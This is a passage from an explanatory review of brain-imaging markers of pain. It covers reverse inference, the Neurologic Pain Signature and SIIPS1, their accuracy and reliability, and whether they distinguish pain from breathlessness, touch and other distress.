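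In reply, Lieberman and Eisenberger said that fear and pain belong together, because the region sounds an alarm in several kinds of distress. If that were true, its activity might be more useful for detecting suffering than a marker of pain alone. But it would also mean that the region is not selective for pain, and the association with reward is hard to fit in. (Lieberman and Eisenberger note that reward mostly activates a part further forward.)

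Some researchers have taken Neurosynth data to support the view that the dorsal anterior cingulate handles how bad pain feels. One group of pain-related words was associated with activity there, while another group, weighted toward touch, was not. But the leading words in the first group were "pain", "painful", "stimulation", "chronic" and "noxious". None of these separates unpleasantness from intensity, so the result is weak support for a link to suffering.

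Yarkoni accepts the more modest claim that parts of the region, especially toward the back, are active more often in studies of painful stimulation than in other studies. Wager and colleagues do not deny that the region contains information about pain. But the more frequent activity in pain studies may be partly an artifact of how researchers run experiments. They can cause fairly intense pain in a scanner by turning up a device, whereas the pictures they use to evoke fear or disgust usually have mild effects. A region that responded equally to equally strong pain and fear would therefore seem to respond more to pain.

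### Task context and rival explanations

Some researchers took Poldrack's critique to mean that all reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls this view too pessimistic. There are two main ways to defend reverse inference.

One way to strengthen the inference is to take account of what the person was doing. Poldrack had noted that the prior should be the probability of a mental process given the task, a point that *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* repeats for marketing research. In 2014 the psychologist Florian Hutzler based a defense of reverse inference on task context. On this view, a region that responds to many things across the literature may still be informative within a single task, where most of those things don't occur.

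Context can change the Bayes factor as well as the prior. The invented test from the first section flagged 90 percent of painful trials. If we know that the only alternative to pain was mild warmth, which the test flagged 5 percent of the time, a flag has a Bayes factor of 18. If the only alternative was a loud bang, which it flagged 40 percent of the time, the factor is 2.25. An experimenter who controls everything that happens in the scanner can therefore make reverse inference quite reliable.

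A scan adds less when the circumstances already make pain likely. If the probability is 90 percent beforehand, activity with a Bayes factor of 4 raises it only to 97 percent. A scan adds even less for an unresponsive patient. When a doctor pinches the patient's hand, the comparison must be with a pinch that causes no pain, rather than with rest or a memory task. Salomons and colleagues found that pinpricks activated the pain matrix even in two people who had never felt pain. If a region responds to 60 percent of pinches that hurt and 55 percent of those that don't, the Bayes factor is about 1.1, and activity raises a probability of 50 percent only to 52 percent.

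Poldrack suggests adding evidence from behavior. He cites an experiment on moral dilemmas in which Greene and colleagues inferred emotion from brain activity and supported the inference with people's response times. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* still objects to this research because the brain regions involved take part in many processes. Researchers also can't add behavioral evidence when a patient shows no behavior to measure.

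The other defense doesn't use a prior. The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2014 that reverse inference should compare hypotheses. Activity favors pain over a rival explanation if it is more likely given pain than given the rival. In the example with 60 and 15 percent, activity favors pain by four to one, whether the prior is 1 percent or 90 percent. Henson (2006) had proposed a related method, using brain scans to choose between psychological theories. Suppose that in one theory two tasks use the same mental process, and in another they use different ones. Different patterns of activity would support the second theory. But *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* warns that both theories may be wrong.

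How strongly brain activity indicates pain depends on which other state pain is compared with. Suppose a region is active in 60 percent of cases of pain and an average of 15 percent of cases without pain. That average could include 5 percent for remembering a word list and 55 percent for hearing a sudden loud noise. Activity would then favor pain over remembering by twelve to one, but barely favor it over the noise. Yarkoni's comparisons show the same problem in real data, where activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate favored pain over touch but not clearly over fear.

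Machery's approach is a good way to describe what a scan contributes because it separates the evidence from the assumptions people bring to it. But a doctor still has to supply a prior to work out how likely the patient is to be in pain, because brain activity can favor pain over touch even when both are improbable.

### Likelihoods belong to a population

Researchers have since tried to strengthen these inferences by using activity across many regions at once. Poldrack had suggested that networks might be more selective than single regions. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes models that learn from many studies to infer mental processes from brain activity. A pattern across the brain could well have a much higher Bayes factor than activity in the insula alone. But the models can learn only from people researchers have scanned.

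These were almost all people who were awake and could report what they felt. P(A | pain) therefore means the probability of activity given pain in an awake person who can report it, and P(A | no pain) is limited to the same kind of person. Either probability could differ in an infant, an anesthetized patient or someone with a brain injury.

If an injury has damaged the region, for example, it might be active in only 20 percent of cases whether or not the patient is in pain. The Bayes factor would then be 1, and neither activity nor a lack of it would change the probability of pain. A doctor who used the figures from the volunteers in our example would be wrongly reassured by a lack of activity, lowering the probability of pain from 50 percent to 32 percent.

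The numbers for the injured patient are invented. To measure the real ones, researchers would first need to know, without relying on the marker, which patients were in pain, as they would to measure sensitivity and specificity.

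## How does a brain signature of pain work, and how accurate is it?

A *brain signature* is a fixed set of weights, one per voxel, that turns a map of brain activity into a single score. Pain and a loud tone can activate the same voxels but in different proportions, so the weights can give them different scores. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) built the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) from scans of 20 healthy volunteers, then tested it on 94 others.

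### Building the Neurologic Pain Signature

The researchers applied heat to each volunteer's left forearm at four levels, adjusted so that one felt warm and the other three felt increasingly painful. The average temperatures ran from 41.0 to 47.1 °C. Each level came up 12 times. A trial began with an eight-second warning, followed by ten seconds of heat and four seconds in which the volunteer recalled the sensation and rated it on a nine-point scale. The researchers turned these data into a signature in five steps:

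1. They averaged each volunteer's brain activity at each heat level, which gave four maps per person, or 80 in all. They averaged the ratings in the same way.
2. They kept only the voxels in regions that Neurosynth, the database of published imaging studies, linked to pain. Because they chose these regions in advance, they could not favor voxels that happened to fit their own volunteers.
3. They looked for groups of voxels whose activity rises and falls together, a method called principal components analysis. With thousands of voxels and only 80 maps, countless sets of weights would match the ratings perfectly, and most of them would fail on anyone new. A much smaller number of shared patterns can describe the same maps.
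4. They used the patterns to predict the ratings and converted the result back into one weight per voxel.
5. They repeated the procedure with one volunteer left out and predicted that person's ratings from the other 19. They did this for every volunteer in turn.

The fourth step uses a form of regression called LASSO, which finds the coefficients *b* that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{m}\Big(y_m - b_0 - \sum_k b_k z_{mk}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |b_k|$$

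Here *y<sub>m</sub>* is the average rating for map *m*, and *z<sub>mk</sub>* is how strongly pattern *k* appears in that map. The first part of the sum is the error in the predicted ratings. The second part penalizes the coefficients, pushing those of unhelpful patterns to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer patterns in the model.

For the volunteers left out, the predicted ratings differed from the real ones by 0.96 points on average and correlated with them at 0.74. The regions with reliably positive weights include the thalamus, the insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the anterior cingulate. These are largely the regions of the pain matrix, so the new part of the NPS is the exact pattern of weights within and across them.

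### From weights to a score

To score a new scan, researchers multiply the activity in each voxel by that voxel's weight and add up the results. Mathematicians call this a *dot product*:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The table works through an invented signature with three voxels, applied to two maps from the same person.

| Voxel | Weight | Activity, painful heat | Weight × activity | Activity, warmth | Weight × activity |
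|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| **Score** | | | **1.55** | | **0.62** |

With a threshold of 1.0, the test correctly flags the painful map and not the warm one. Voxel C has a negative weight, so activity there lowers the score. The NPS also has negative weights, for example in the posterior cingulate cortex. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022) found that the regions with negative weights generally predicted pain less well than those with positive ones (*Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*).

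A dot product depends on both the strength and the pattern of the activity. If every voxel responded twice as strongly to the warmth, the score would double to 1.24 and the test would classify it as pain, although the pattern had not changed. Researchers can remove the effect of overall strength by dividing the score by the magnitudes of the two lists of numbers, which gives the cosine similarity. In the example, it is 0.87 for the painful map and 0.71 for the warm one, however strongly the brain responds. Han and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two methods, and used the dot product because most other studies do.

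Since the weights are fixed, other laboratories can test the same signature on their own volunteers. *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, for instance, applies the original researchers' weights to new scans. This is an advantage over claims about "the insula", because two research groups may use that term for points several centimeters apart.

### The four studies

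Wager and colleagues tested the signature in three further studies without changing its weights. The table gives the main results. In the forced-choice test, the researchers compared two maps from the same person and classified the one with the higher score as coming from the more painful condition.

| Study | Comparison | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
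| 1 (20 people) | Painful heat and warmth | 1.40 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 1 | Painful heat and anticipating it | 0.36 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | Painful heat and recalling it | 0.54 | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| 2 (33 people) | Painful and painless heat | 1.32 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| 3 (40 people) | Painful heat and warmth | 1.40 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| 3 | Painful heat and photo of ex-partner | 1.40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
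| 4 (21 people) | Painful heat and warmth, before drug | 1.40 | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | Painful heat and warmth, on drug | 1.61 | 86% | 62% | 76% |

The first study's figures are the highest, partly because its comparisons were easy. Nothing touches the skin while people anticipate or recall pain, so a signature could distinguish pain from both by detecting any strong sensation. The researchers also chose the best threshold for each comparison after seeing the scores.

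In the second study, each volunteer received 75 heat stimuli at six temperatures and said after each one whether it hurt. Among the painful stimuli, the score predicted how much pain people reported, even after the researchers controlled for temperature. This is good evidence that the NPS measures more than the heat reaching the skin. Among the painless stimuli, the score predicted the reported warmth only weakly, and it did not do so reliably once the researchers controlled for temperature.

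The volunteers in the third study had recently been through an unwanted breakup. In the scanner they received painful heat and mild warmth, and looked at photos of their ex-partner and of a close friend. Seeing the ex-partner's photo was about as distressing as the heat, and it activated many of the same regions. With a threshold of 1.40, the signature classified as pain 85 percent of the maps from painful heat, but also 27 percent of those from the ex-partner photos and 12 percent of those from the friend photos. In a forced choice between the ex-partner and the friend, its accuracy was 56 percent, no better than chance.

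The signature might only be distinguishing heat on the skin from a picture, so Wager and colleagues looked separately at the weights within regions that both the heat and the photo of the ex-partner had activated, including the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula. The pattern within a single region still distinguished pain from warmth and from the photo with an average accuracy of 78 percent. This supports Wager's view that shared regions can contain distinguishable patterns. But a photo does not cause a bodily sensation comparable to painful heat, so the study does not show how the signature would respond to an equally intense but painless stimulus.

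The fourth study tested whether a painkiller lowers the score. Volunteers received the opioid remifentanil in two series of trials. In one they knew they were getting the drug, and in the other the researchers told them they weren't. At the peak dose, the signature response was 53 percent lower, with no difference between the two series. The drop therefore seems to come from the drug rather than from knowing about it. We can't tell from this result whether the NPS follows the feeling or the incoming damage signals, because an opioid can reduce both.

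### Why forced choice does better

People differ in how strongly their blood vessels respond to the same neural activity. Suppose three people have the same pattern of activity as in the three-voxel example, but the second person's BOLD response is twice as strong as the first's, and the third's is half as strong as the first's.

| Person | Warm score | Painful score | With a threshold of 1.0 | Forced choice |
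|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical response | 0.62 | 1.55 | Both correct | Correct |
| Double response | 1.24 | 3.10 | Flags the warmth as pain | Correct |
| Half response | 0.31 | 0.78 | Misses the pain | Correct |

No single threshold separates painful from warm for all three people, because the second person's warm score is higher than the third person's painful score. A forced choice compares each person's painful score only with their own warm score, so the differences between people cancel out.

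The third study suggests how much this helps. With the fixed threshold, the signature classified about 79 percent of the painful and ex-partner maps correctly. If we drew one map of each kind at random from anyone in the study, the painful map would score higher about 88 percent of the time, judging by the study's area under the curve, a summary of performance across all thresholds. When both maps came from the same person, the painful map scored higher 95 percent of the time. So some of the gain comes from having two maps to compare, and the rest from both maps coming from the same person.

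But in a forced-choice test, the stimulus with the higher score is classed as the more painful one, even if neither hurts. In the second study, the signature was also 100 percent accurate at telling intense painless warmth from mild warmth. A doctor who ran the same comparison on an unresponsive patient would learn which stimulus produced the higher score, but would need a threshold to tell whether either was painful.

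Thresholds also depend on the scanner. Studies 1, 3 and 4 used a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, while study 2 used a 3-tesla one. Field strength affects the size of the BOLD signal, from which the score is calculated, so Wager and colleagues estimated the threshold again for study 2 and got 1.32 instead of 1.40. They estimated it from the same volunteers whose trials they then classified, so the 93 percent is probably a little too high.

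In the third study, which used the original threshold, specificity against warmth was only 78 percent. Part of that drop may be noise, because the researchers averaged only 8 trials per condition, compared with a mean of 24 painful and 36 painless trials per person in the second study. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using patients who can say when they are in pain.

### Single trials, different people and repeated scans

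Han and colleagues, who include several of the signature's creators, tested it in eight studies with 295 healthy participants whose scans had not been used to build it. For each participant, they calculated the correlation between the signature's score and pain ratings from one trial to the next. They report a "very large" effect size of 1.45, which means that the average correlation was 1.45 standard deviations above zero. This shows that the link is consistent across people, but not that it is strong. The average correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 across the studies, and even a correlation of 0.35 leaves 88 percent of the variation in ratings unexplained. Much of the accuracy in the 2013 studies comes from averaging over many trials.

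The score is much worse at showing which of two people is in more pain. The average correlation between people's scores and their pain ratings was 0.20, and the correlation was statistically significant in only one of the eight studies. That study was the smallest, with 17 participants, and one of only two that adjusted the heat to each person. Han and colleagues suggest that some people may report pain more stoically, while the scores may differ because of head movement, breathing, heart rate or the strength of the BOLD response. They conclude that the NPS is "not a surrogate" for individual differences in pain reports.

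This weakness matters most for people who can't report their pain. Researchers can learn what a high score looks like for a particular volunteer, but they can only compare an unresponsive patient's score with other people's, and the NPS is worst at that comparison. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* reports a slightly more favorable result, in that the NPS significantly predicted differences in pain sensitivity in a new sample. But the NPS seemed to generalize less well to datasets with older participants and chronic pain patients than a model built for comparing people did.

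Han and colleagues also measured whether people get roughly the same score when retested. They used the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if differences between people are stable and close to 0 if they are mostly noise. By convention, they rate values above 0.75 as excellent and values below 0.40 as poor.

| Interval between measurements | Trials per person | NPS score | Pain ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
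| Within one session (295 people) | 69.5 on average | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| About five days (29 people) | 30 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| About one month (40 people) | 5 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The one-month figures come from patients with chronic back pain who felt pressure on a thumbnail. The low value for the NPS may reflect the small number of trials more than the delay, because scores from the other studies were about as unreliable when based on only five trials. On average, the NPS needed at least 60 trials to reach excellent reliability, while pain ratings usually needed one. Sixty painful stimuli are a lot to ask of a volunteer, and harder to justify for a patient who can't consent.

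A person's score can also be stable for reasons unrelated to pain. For example, someone whose blood vessels always respond strongly will have a high score at every visit, whatever they feel. One way to remove such effects is to subtract the response to low heat from the response to high heat. When Han and colleagues did this, average reliability fell from 0.81 to 0.25. They suggest that the subtraction may have combined the noise of both measurements, which would be a technical problem, or that the original scores may have been reliable partly because they included an ordinary response to touch and warmth. If the second explanation is right, part of the score did not measure pain.

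*Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* found that the score rose differently with intensity for heat than for pressure, and was highest for the most intense heat. The same score may therefore correspond to different amounts of pain, depending on the cause.

### A second signature for what the first leaves out

The same stimulus can hurt more on one occasion than on another, and the NPS explains only some of this variation. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* (Woo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) introduced a second signature to predict the rest, called the stimulus intensity independent pain signature (SIIPS1).

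Suppose a volunteer rates heat of 47 °C at 50 out of 100 on average, but rates one trial 62. If a slightly high NPS score on that trial accounts for 4 of the 12 extra points, SIIPS1 is meant to predict the remaining 8. Woo and colleagues calculated this remainder for each of 6,740 painful trials from 137 people. They also removed the effects of temperature and the NPS from the brain activity, so that SIIPS1 couldn't simply duplicate the NPS. They then found the weights that best predicted each person's remainders and combined them into one map, giving more weight to people whose ratings were easier to predict.

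Some of the resulting weights are in pain matrix regions such as the insula and cingulate cortex, and others are in regions not known to receive damage signals from the spinal cord. For example, more activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was associated with more pain. More activity in most of the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which are involved in motivation and value, was associated with less pain.

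Woo and colleagues tested SIIPS1 on 46 people from two other studies. It explained 6.7 percent of the variation in single-trial pain ratings beyond what the NPS explained, and the NPS explained 6.3 percent beyond what SIIPS1 explained. Across all six studies, the two signatures together explained about a quarter of the variation, including the part they share. They could distinguish a trial in the most painful 30 percent from one in the least painful 30 percent with about 80 percent accuracy. When the researchers averaged four or more trials with similar ratings, accuracy rose above 94 percent.

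SIIPS1 is useful because much of what makes pain better or worse, such as expectation, does not depend on the stimulus. But the remainder of a rating includes everything else that can change the number a person gives. If a volunteer felt the same pain twice but rated it 50 and then 58 because they used the scale differently, the extra 8 points would look just like extra pain. Some of the signature may therefore reflect how people judge and report pain rather than how much it hurts. Its developers describe SIIPS1 as one candidate among possibly several such signatures, hence the "1" in its name.

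### What the signatures are supposed to measure

In 2013, Wager and colleagues claimed only that fMRI can assess pain from heat in healthy people. They said that the NPS had not been validated for clinical pain and that doctors could not yet use it in clinical tests. They also expected that different parts of the body and different causes of pain might need their own signatures. Most importantly for patients with brain injuries, they warned that a low score could not rule out pain in someone whose brain produces it in an unusual way. The patent application, Lindquist and Wager (2016), *FMRI-BASED NEUROLOGIC SIGNATURE OF PHYSICAL PAIN*, covers more: methods for detecting pain, diagnosing pain-related nerve conditions and evaluating painkillers.

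Researchers have also changed how they describe what the NPS measures. The 2013 paper related it mainly to "the subjective sensation of pain", and to some degree to the overall intensity of bodily stimulation. Han and colleagues call it a measure of "pain-related physiology". *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* uses it as a marker of nociceptive processes, partly because placebos can reduce people's pain while barely changing the score. The later descriptions are safer because the score only weakly follows differences between people.

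None of these studies was designed to measure suffering. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* describes the NPS as probably a mixture of nociceptive and emotional aspects of pain, and notes that the original studies did not separate intensity from unpleasantness. Ratings of the two typically correlate above 0.9, so in ordinary volunteers a signature trained on one will predict the other almost as well.

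## Does the signature still pick out pain when other stimuli are as intense and as unpleasant?

The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) did well in its early tests partly because mild warmth and photos of an ex-partner are easy to distinguish from painful heat. In 2016, Li Hu and Gian Domenico Iannetti criticized how researchers used machine learning to predict pain from brain scans. Liang and colleagues, including Iannetti, later applied this criticism to the NPS. They pointed out that in the studies that seemed to show its specificity, researchers had either not matched the painless condition to the pain for salience and unpleasantness, or had used one that did not involve the body. The NPS might therefore respond to any bodily sensation that is strong enough.

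Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2016), in *Issues in Pain Prediction*, accepted that the field needs rules for machine learning to prevent spurious conclusions, but disagreed with parts of the critique. A fair comparison would use a painless stimulus that people feel in their bodies and find as intense and unpleasant as the pain. Such stimuli are hard to find, and most experiments have met only some of these conditions.

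### Rejection and other people's pain

Social rejection matches pain in unpleasantness but not in bodily sensation. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, report that the NPS distinguishes pain from rejection with sensitivity and specificity above 90 percent, citing a 2014 study by Woo, Koban and colleagues. That specificity is well above what the original breakup experiment found with a fixed threshold, so the figure probably comes from forced-choice tests.

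Krishnan and colleagues used a closer match in their own experiment. They applied heat at 46, 47 and 48 °C to the forearm and foot of 28 volunteers. They also showed the volunteers photos of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries were happening to their own bodies. The average ratings for the heat and the photos were almost identical. In all 28 people, the NPS score was higher for the heat than for the photos, and higher for the hottest stimulus than for the mildest. It was higher for the worst injuries than for the mildest in only 9 of the 28, which is no better than chance.

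Even the worst photos did not raise the NPS score, which is good evidence that the NPS does not simply measure how much something captures attention. But equal ratings don't guarantee equal experiences. Someone who rates an imagined injury as highly as a real burn probably doesn't feel as bad, and someone viewing a photo can look away.

The photos also produced scores below zero. Krishnan and colleagues traced this to brain regions that have negative weights and respond when people look at pictures, including part of the visual cortex. Looking at almost anything complicated might therefore lower the score and could hide a small rise caused by distress. The negative weights may have little to do with pain. When Liang and colleagues trained new classifiers to distinguish pain from touch, sound and light, they found very few voxels with consistently negative weights. They suspect that the negative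 regions of the NPS depend on the particular data and method used to build it.

### Pain inside the body

A marker of pain also has to work for pain that doesn't come from the skin. Van Oudenhove, Kragel and colleagues (2020), in *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, applied the NPS to data from 165 people in seven studies. In four, researchers caused pain or discomfort by stretching the esophagus, stomach or rectum. The others used pressure on the vulva or heat on the skin. The scores below are cosine similarities.

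| Stimulus | People | Average NPS score | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching of the stomach | 15 | 0.043 | 87% |
| Stretching of the rectum | 15 | 0.045 | 93% |
| Stretching of the rectum | 29 | 0.053 | 97% |
| Heat on the skin | 33 | 0.089 | 100% |
| Pressure on the vulva | 15 | 0.093 | 100% |
| Stretching of the esophagus | 30 | 0.122 | 100% |
| Heat on the skin | 28 | 0.132 | 100% |

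The NPS responded in 98 percent of the participants, so it detects more than heat on the skin. But its response to stimulation of the stomach and rectum was at most about half as strong as its response to heat. A threshold suited to burns could easily miss a patient with severe bowel pain. The forced-choice figures also make the NPS look more accurate than it is, because some of the studies compared the unpleasant stimulus with no stimulus.

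To test specificity, Van Oudenhove and colleagues used six other pain studies and twelve studies in which people did demanding mental tasks or experienced negative emotions, with 15 people in each study. With a single cutoff, sensitivity was 73 percent and specificity was 92 percent, so the test flagged roughly 66 of the 90 people in pain and 14 of the 180 others. A flag was about nine times as likely in the pain studies as in the others. This is fairly strong evidence, though the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on these same people. The comparison also has the weakness that Hu and Iannetti's side criticized, because mental tasks and upsetting pictures are not bodily sensations.

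### Breathlessness and finger tapping

Breathlessness is a much harder test because people feel it in their bodies, it is difficult to ignore, and it can be frightening. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*, which Wager co-wrote, reports on 40 volunteers who breathed in against a resistance while in the scanner. A symbol on a screen warned them that the resistance was coming. In another task, they tapped their right thumb against their fingers for 15 seconds.

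The NPS responded to all of these conditions, with average scores of 54.6 for the resistance, 53.2 for waiting for it and 70.5 for finger tapping. Finger tapping is neither painful nor particularly unpleasant, so these results are hard to explain as a response to distress.

We can't tell whether the scores were as high as they would have been for pain, because nobody in the study received a painful stimulus. The thresholds from the original studies don't carry over to these scans. If painful heat had scored 300 in this scanner, a threshold of 150 would have easily separated it from tapping, but if it had scored 80, no threshold would have worked well. We can conclude only that a score above zero is not evidence of pain in particular.

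A second group of 19 volunteers breathed against a resistance after receiving either the opioid remifentanil or salt water. After salt water, they rated the breathlessness 71 out of 100 for intensity and 61 for unpleasantness. The drug barely changed the intensity, at 68, but lowered the unpleasantness to 49. The average NPS score for breathlessness fell from 37.8 to 12.8, which was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06), but local responses within the signature did fall significantly in the insula, thalamus and some other regions. Remifentanil had also lowered the NPS response to heat in the original research. If it has the same effect without pain, a lower score after an opioid doesn't show that the earlier score was measuring pain.

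The NPS responds to finger tapping but not to a photo of a crushed hand. The paper suggests this is because emotional pictures engage quite different brain systems from pain, whereas tapping, breathing and pain all involve sensing the body, paying attention to it and preparing to act. This supports Hu and Iannetti's side of the argument. The signature had passed earlier tests against very upsetting experiences, but few of those experiences were bodily.

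The researchers propose also requiring, for example, activity in the dorsal posterior insula that matches the signature's local pattern. None of the conditions raised the score in that region. But they noticed this after seeing the data, so the combined rule needs testing on new people, preferably with painful heat and breathlessness in the same session.

### Matching pain with touch, sound and light

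Liang and colleagues made the closest comparison so far between pain and a painless sensation of equal strength. They used scans of the 14 people in Oxford whom Mouraux and colleagues had tested with pain, touch, sound and light. They also used scans of 51 people in Tianjin, who received only the painful laser pulses and the harmless electrical ones, each at a low and a high intensity.

In the Oxford group, nine people rated the laser (pain) as more salient than the electrical pulse (touch), and five rated it as less salient. The researchers kept those five and chose five of the nine whose differences were about as large in the opposite direction. Average salience was then 5.50 for pain and 5.53 for touch, and a classifier that picked the more salient stimulus would be right for only half of the people. The same procedure left ten people for the comparison with sound and eight for the comparison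 with light.

The Tianjin volunteers had rated the intensity of every stimulus, so Liang and colleagues could match individual trials. They paired each laser pulse with an electrical pulse rated within half a point of it, and discarded the laser pulses that had no match. The average ratings of the two sets were 4.33 and 4.34 out of 10. In a separate experiment without a scanner, painful and electrical pulses of equal intensity were also about equally salient and unpleasant. The match for unpleasantness is therefore indirect, but better than in any of the other studies.

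The researchers then trained new classifiers on the regions of the pain matrix. Like the NPS, each classifier is a set of voxel weights, but these weights come from a method called a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of brain maps. To stop the classifiers from relying on overall strength, they also rescaled each map:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s}$$

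Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the activity in one voxel, *x̄* is the average over all voxels in the map, and *s* is their standard deviation. Suppose four voxels respond to painful heat with 4, 1, 3 and 2. After rescaling, the values are 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 and −0.45. Doubling the responses to 8, 2, 6 and 4 gives the same rescaled values, because rescaling keeps only the pattern across voxels.

Within each set of scans, the classifiers distinguished pain from the matched painless stimuli better than chance, but some of these results are weak evidence of a signature specific to pain. In the Oxford data, a classifier restricted to voxels *outside* the pain matrix told pain from light with 100 percent accuracy and pain from sound with 90 percent, presumably because those voxels included the visual and auditory cortex. It told pain from touch with only 55 percent accuracy, which is close to chance, so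 touch is the more informative comparison.

A classifier trained on the Tianjin scans distinguished pain from touch in the Oxford scans with 80 percent accuracy, and one trained on the Oxford scans reached 69 percent on the Tianjin scans. The scanners and the timing of the stimuli differed between the two sites, so this is the best evidence that the patterns aren't peculiar to one laboratory. Classifiers using voxels outside the pain matrix failed this test, and so did those using any single region within it. The information that distinguishes pain from touch therefore seems to be spread across the pain matrix.

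These results also qualify what Mouraux and colleagues had found in the same Oxford volunteers. In the larger Tianjin group, eight of the ten regions tested responded more strongly to pain than to equally intense touch. With 14 people, such differences appeared or disappeared depending on how the researchers processed the data. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists. In *Pain is what you think*, Powers, Koning and colleagues (2024) found no overall difference between painful heat and harmless warmth in how 19 people's brain regions were connected, although the volunteers' ratings of the two clearly differed.

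The two exceptions in Tianjin were the left and right sides of the anterior and middle cingulate cortex. If the pain and the touch were equally unpleasant, we would expect a region that tracks unpleasantness to respond equally to both. We would also expect an equal response from a region that tracks salience, so we can't tell from this result which of the two the cingulate tracks.

The main weakness is that the Oxford groups were small after matching. If the test used the same ten people, 80 percent accuracy means that the classifier got 16 of 20 maps right, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 percent. The 69 percent figure is based on many more test maps, but its classifier was trained on very few people.

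The laser differed from the electrical pulse in more than being painful. Liang and colleagues point out that it was the only hot stimulus and the only one to engage the spinothalamic system, which carries signals of heat and tissue damage up the spinal cord. Their classifiers could have detected the heat or the damage signals rather than the pain. To rule this out, researchers would need a stimulus that sends the same signals without hurting.

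### Does this vindicate the NPS?

Liang and colleagues showed that scans of the pain matrix contain information about pain that salience and intensity don't explain, but they did not show that the NPS uses this information. They fitted new classifier weights to the distinction they were testing, whereas the weights of the NPS come from scans of people who felt heat ranging from warm to very painful.

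In that original training, stronger heat was both more painful and more salient, so nothing in the training required the method to separate the two. Both kinds of information were available, since Liang and colleagues could also train classifiers on the same regions to tell intense stimuli from mild ones, whichever sense they came through. These classifiers carried over less well to the other laboratory, with accuracies of 70 and 58 percent. The NPS weights might therefore reflect mostly pain, mostly intensity, or a mixture.

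Comparing the maps of weights gives only weak evidence on this question. The NPS and the new classifiers give positive weights to many of the same areas, including parts of the insula, thalamus and cingulate cortex. A direct test would apply the unchanged NPS to scans taken during pain and touch that people find equally intense and unpleasant, and count how often the pain scans score higher.

Hu and Iannetti have since helped build a signature of their own. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* examines why the same stimulus hurts some people more than others, using data from 399 people who received painful laser pulses as well as harmless touch, sound and light. All four kinds of stimulus activated largely the same areas, as in the older studies. But people who gave higher pain ratings also had stronger responses to the laser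 in much of the pain matrix, while for sound and light, ratings and responses were linked only in small, scattered patches.

Touch was again hard to distinguish from pain, because its link with brain activity differed significantly from that of pain only in a few small areas, mainly ones involved in touch and movement. The new signature explained about 24 percent of the differences in pain ratings among 200 people whose data the researchers had set aside, which is useful for research but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The study also found that half of the voxels linked to pain sensitivity could be detected reliably only with at least 280 people, far more than most of the experiments above had.

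To their credit, both sides produced some of the results that were most awkward for their own positions. Wager helped to show that breathlessness raises the NPS response, and Iannetti helped to show that the pain matrix contains information about pain after all.

### Specificity to pain and coverage of suffering

A signature's response to breathlessness is always an error if the goal is to detect pain, but it may be correct if the goal is to detect suffering. The table compares these two standards, assuming that each unpleasant experience is bad enough to count as suffering.

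| Experience | NPS response | As a test for pain | As a test for suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat | Strong | Correct | Correct |
| Social rejection | Mostly below the pain threshold | Mostly correct | Mostly a miss |
| Distress at someone else's injury | Below zero | Correct | A miss |
| Breathlessness | Above zero | Possibly a false alarm | Possibly correct |
| Finger tapping | Above zero | Possibly a false alarm | Possibly a false alarm |

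Making a marker more specific to pain can make it worse at detecting suffering. In a hypothetical group of 100 suffering patients, 50 suffer from pain, 20 from breathlessness and 30 from fear or grief. A marker that flags 90 percent of the patients with pain or breathlessness detects 63 of the 100. If researchers refine it so that it no longer responds to breathlessness but still flags 90 percent of the patients in pain, it detects only 45.

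A positive result from the refined marker would be more informative than a negative one. If the marker wrongly flags 8 percent of patients who aren't suffering, and a patient has a 50 percent chance of suffering before the scan, a positive result raises that chance to 85 percent. A negative result lowers it only to 37 percent, because more than half of the suffering patients would test negative.

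How much a signature's specificity to pain matters depends on the decision. An insurer checking a claim of back pain needs a marker that doesn't respond to the claimant's worry about the claim. A doctor deciding whether to sedate an unresponsive patient has more reason to fear missing distress of any kind, and would probably accept more false alarms to avoid missing it.

Researchers could instead use several markers, one for each kind of distress. They have already built signatures for rejection, for negative emotion caused by pictures and for seeing other people's pain. Krishnan and colleagues' signature for observed pain scored the worst injuries higher than the mildest in all 28 volunteers, but it couldn't reliably distinguish strong from weak heat on the volunteers' own skin. Its weights were almost uncorrelated with the NPS's. In Van Oudenhove and colleagues' data, brain responses to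 pain had an average correlation of 0.074 with the NPS, compared with 0.017 for the rejection signature, 0.006 for the negative-emotion signature and −0.012 for the observed-pain signature.

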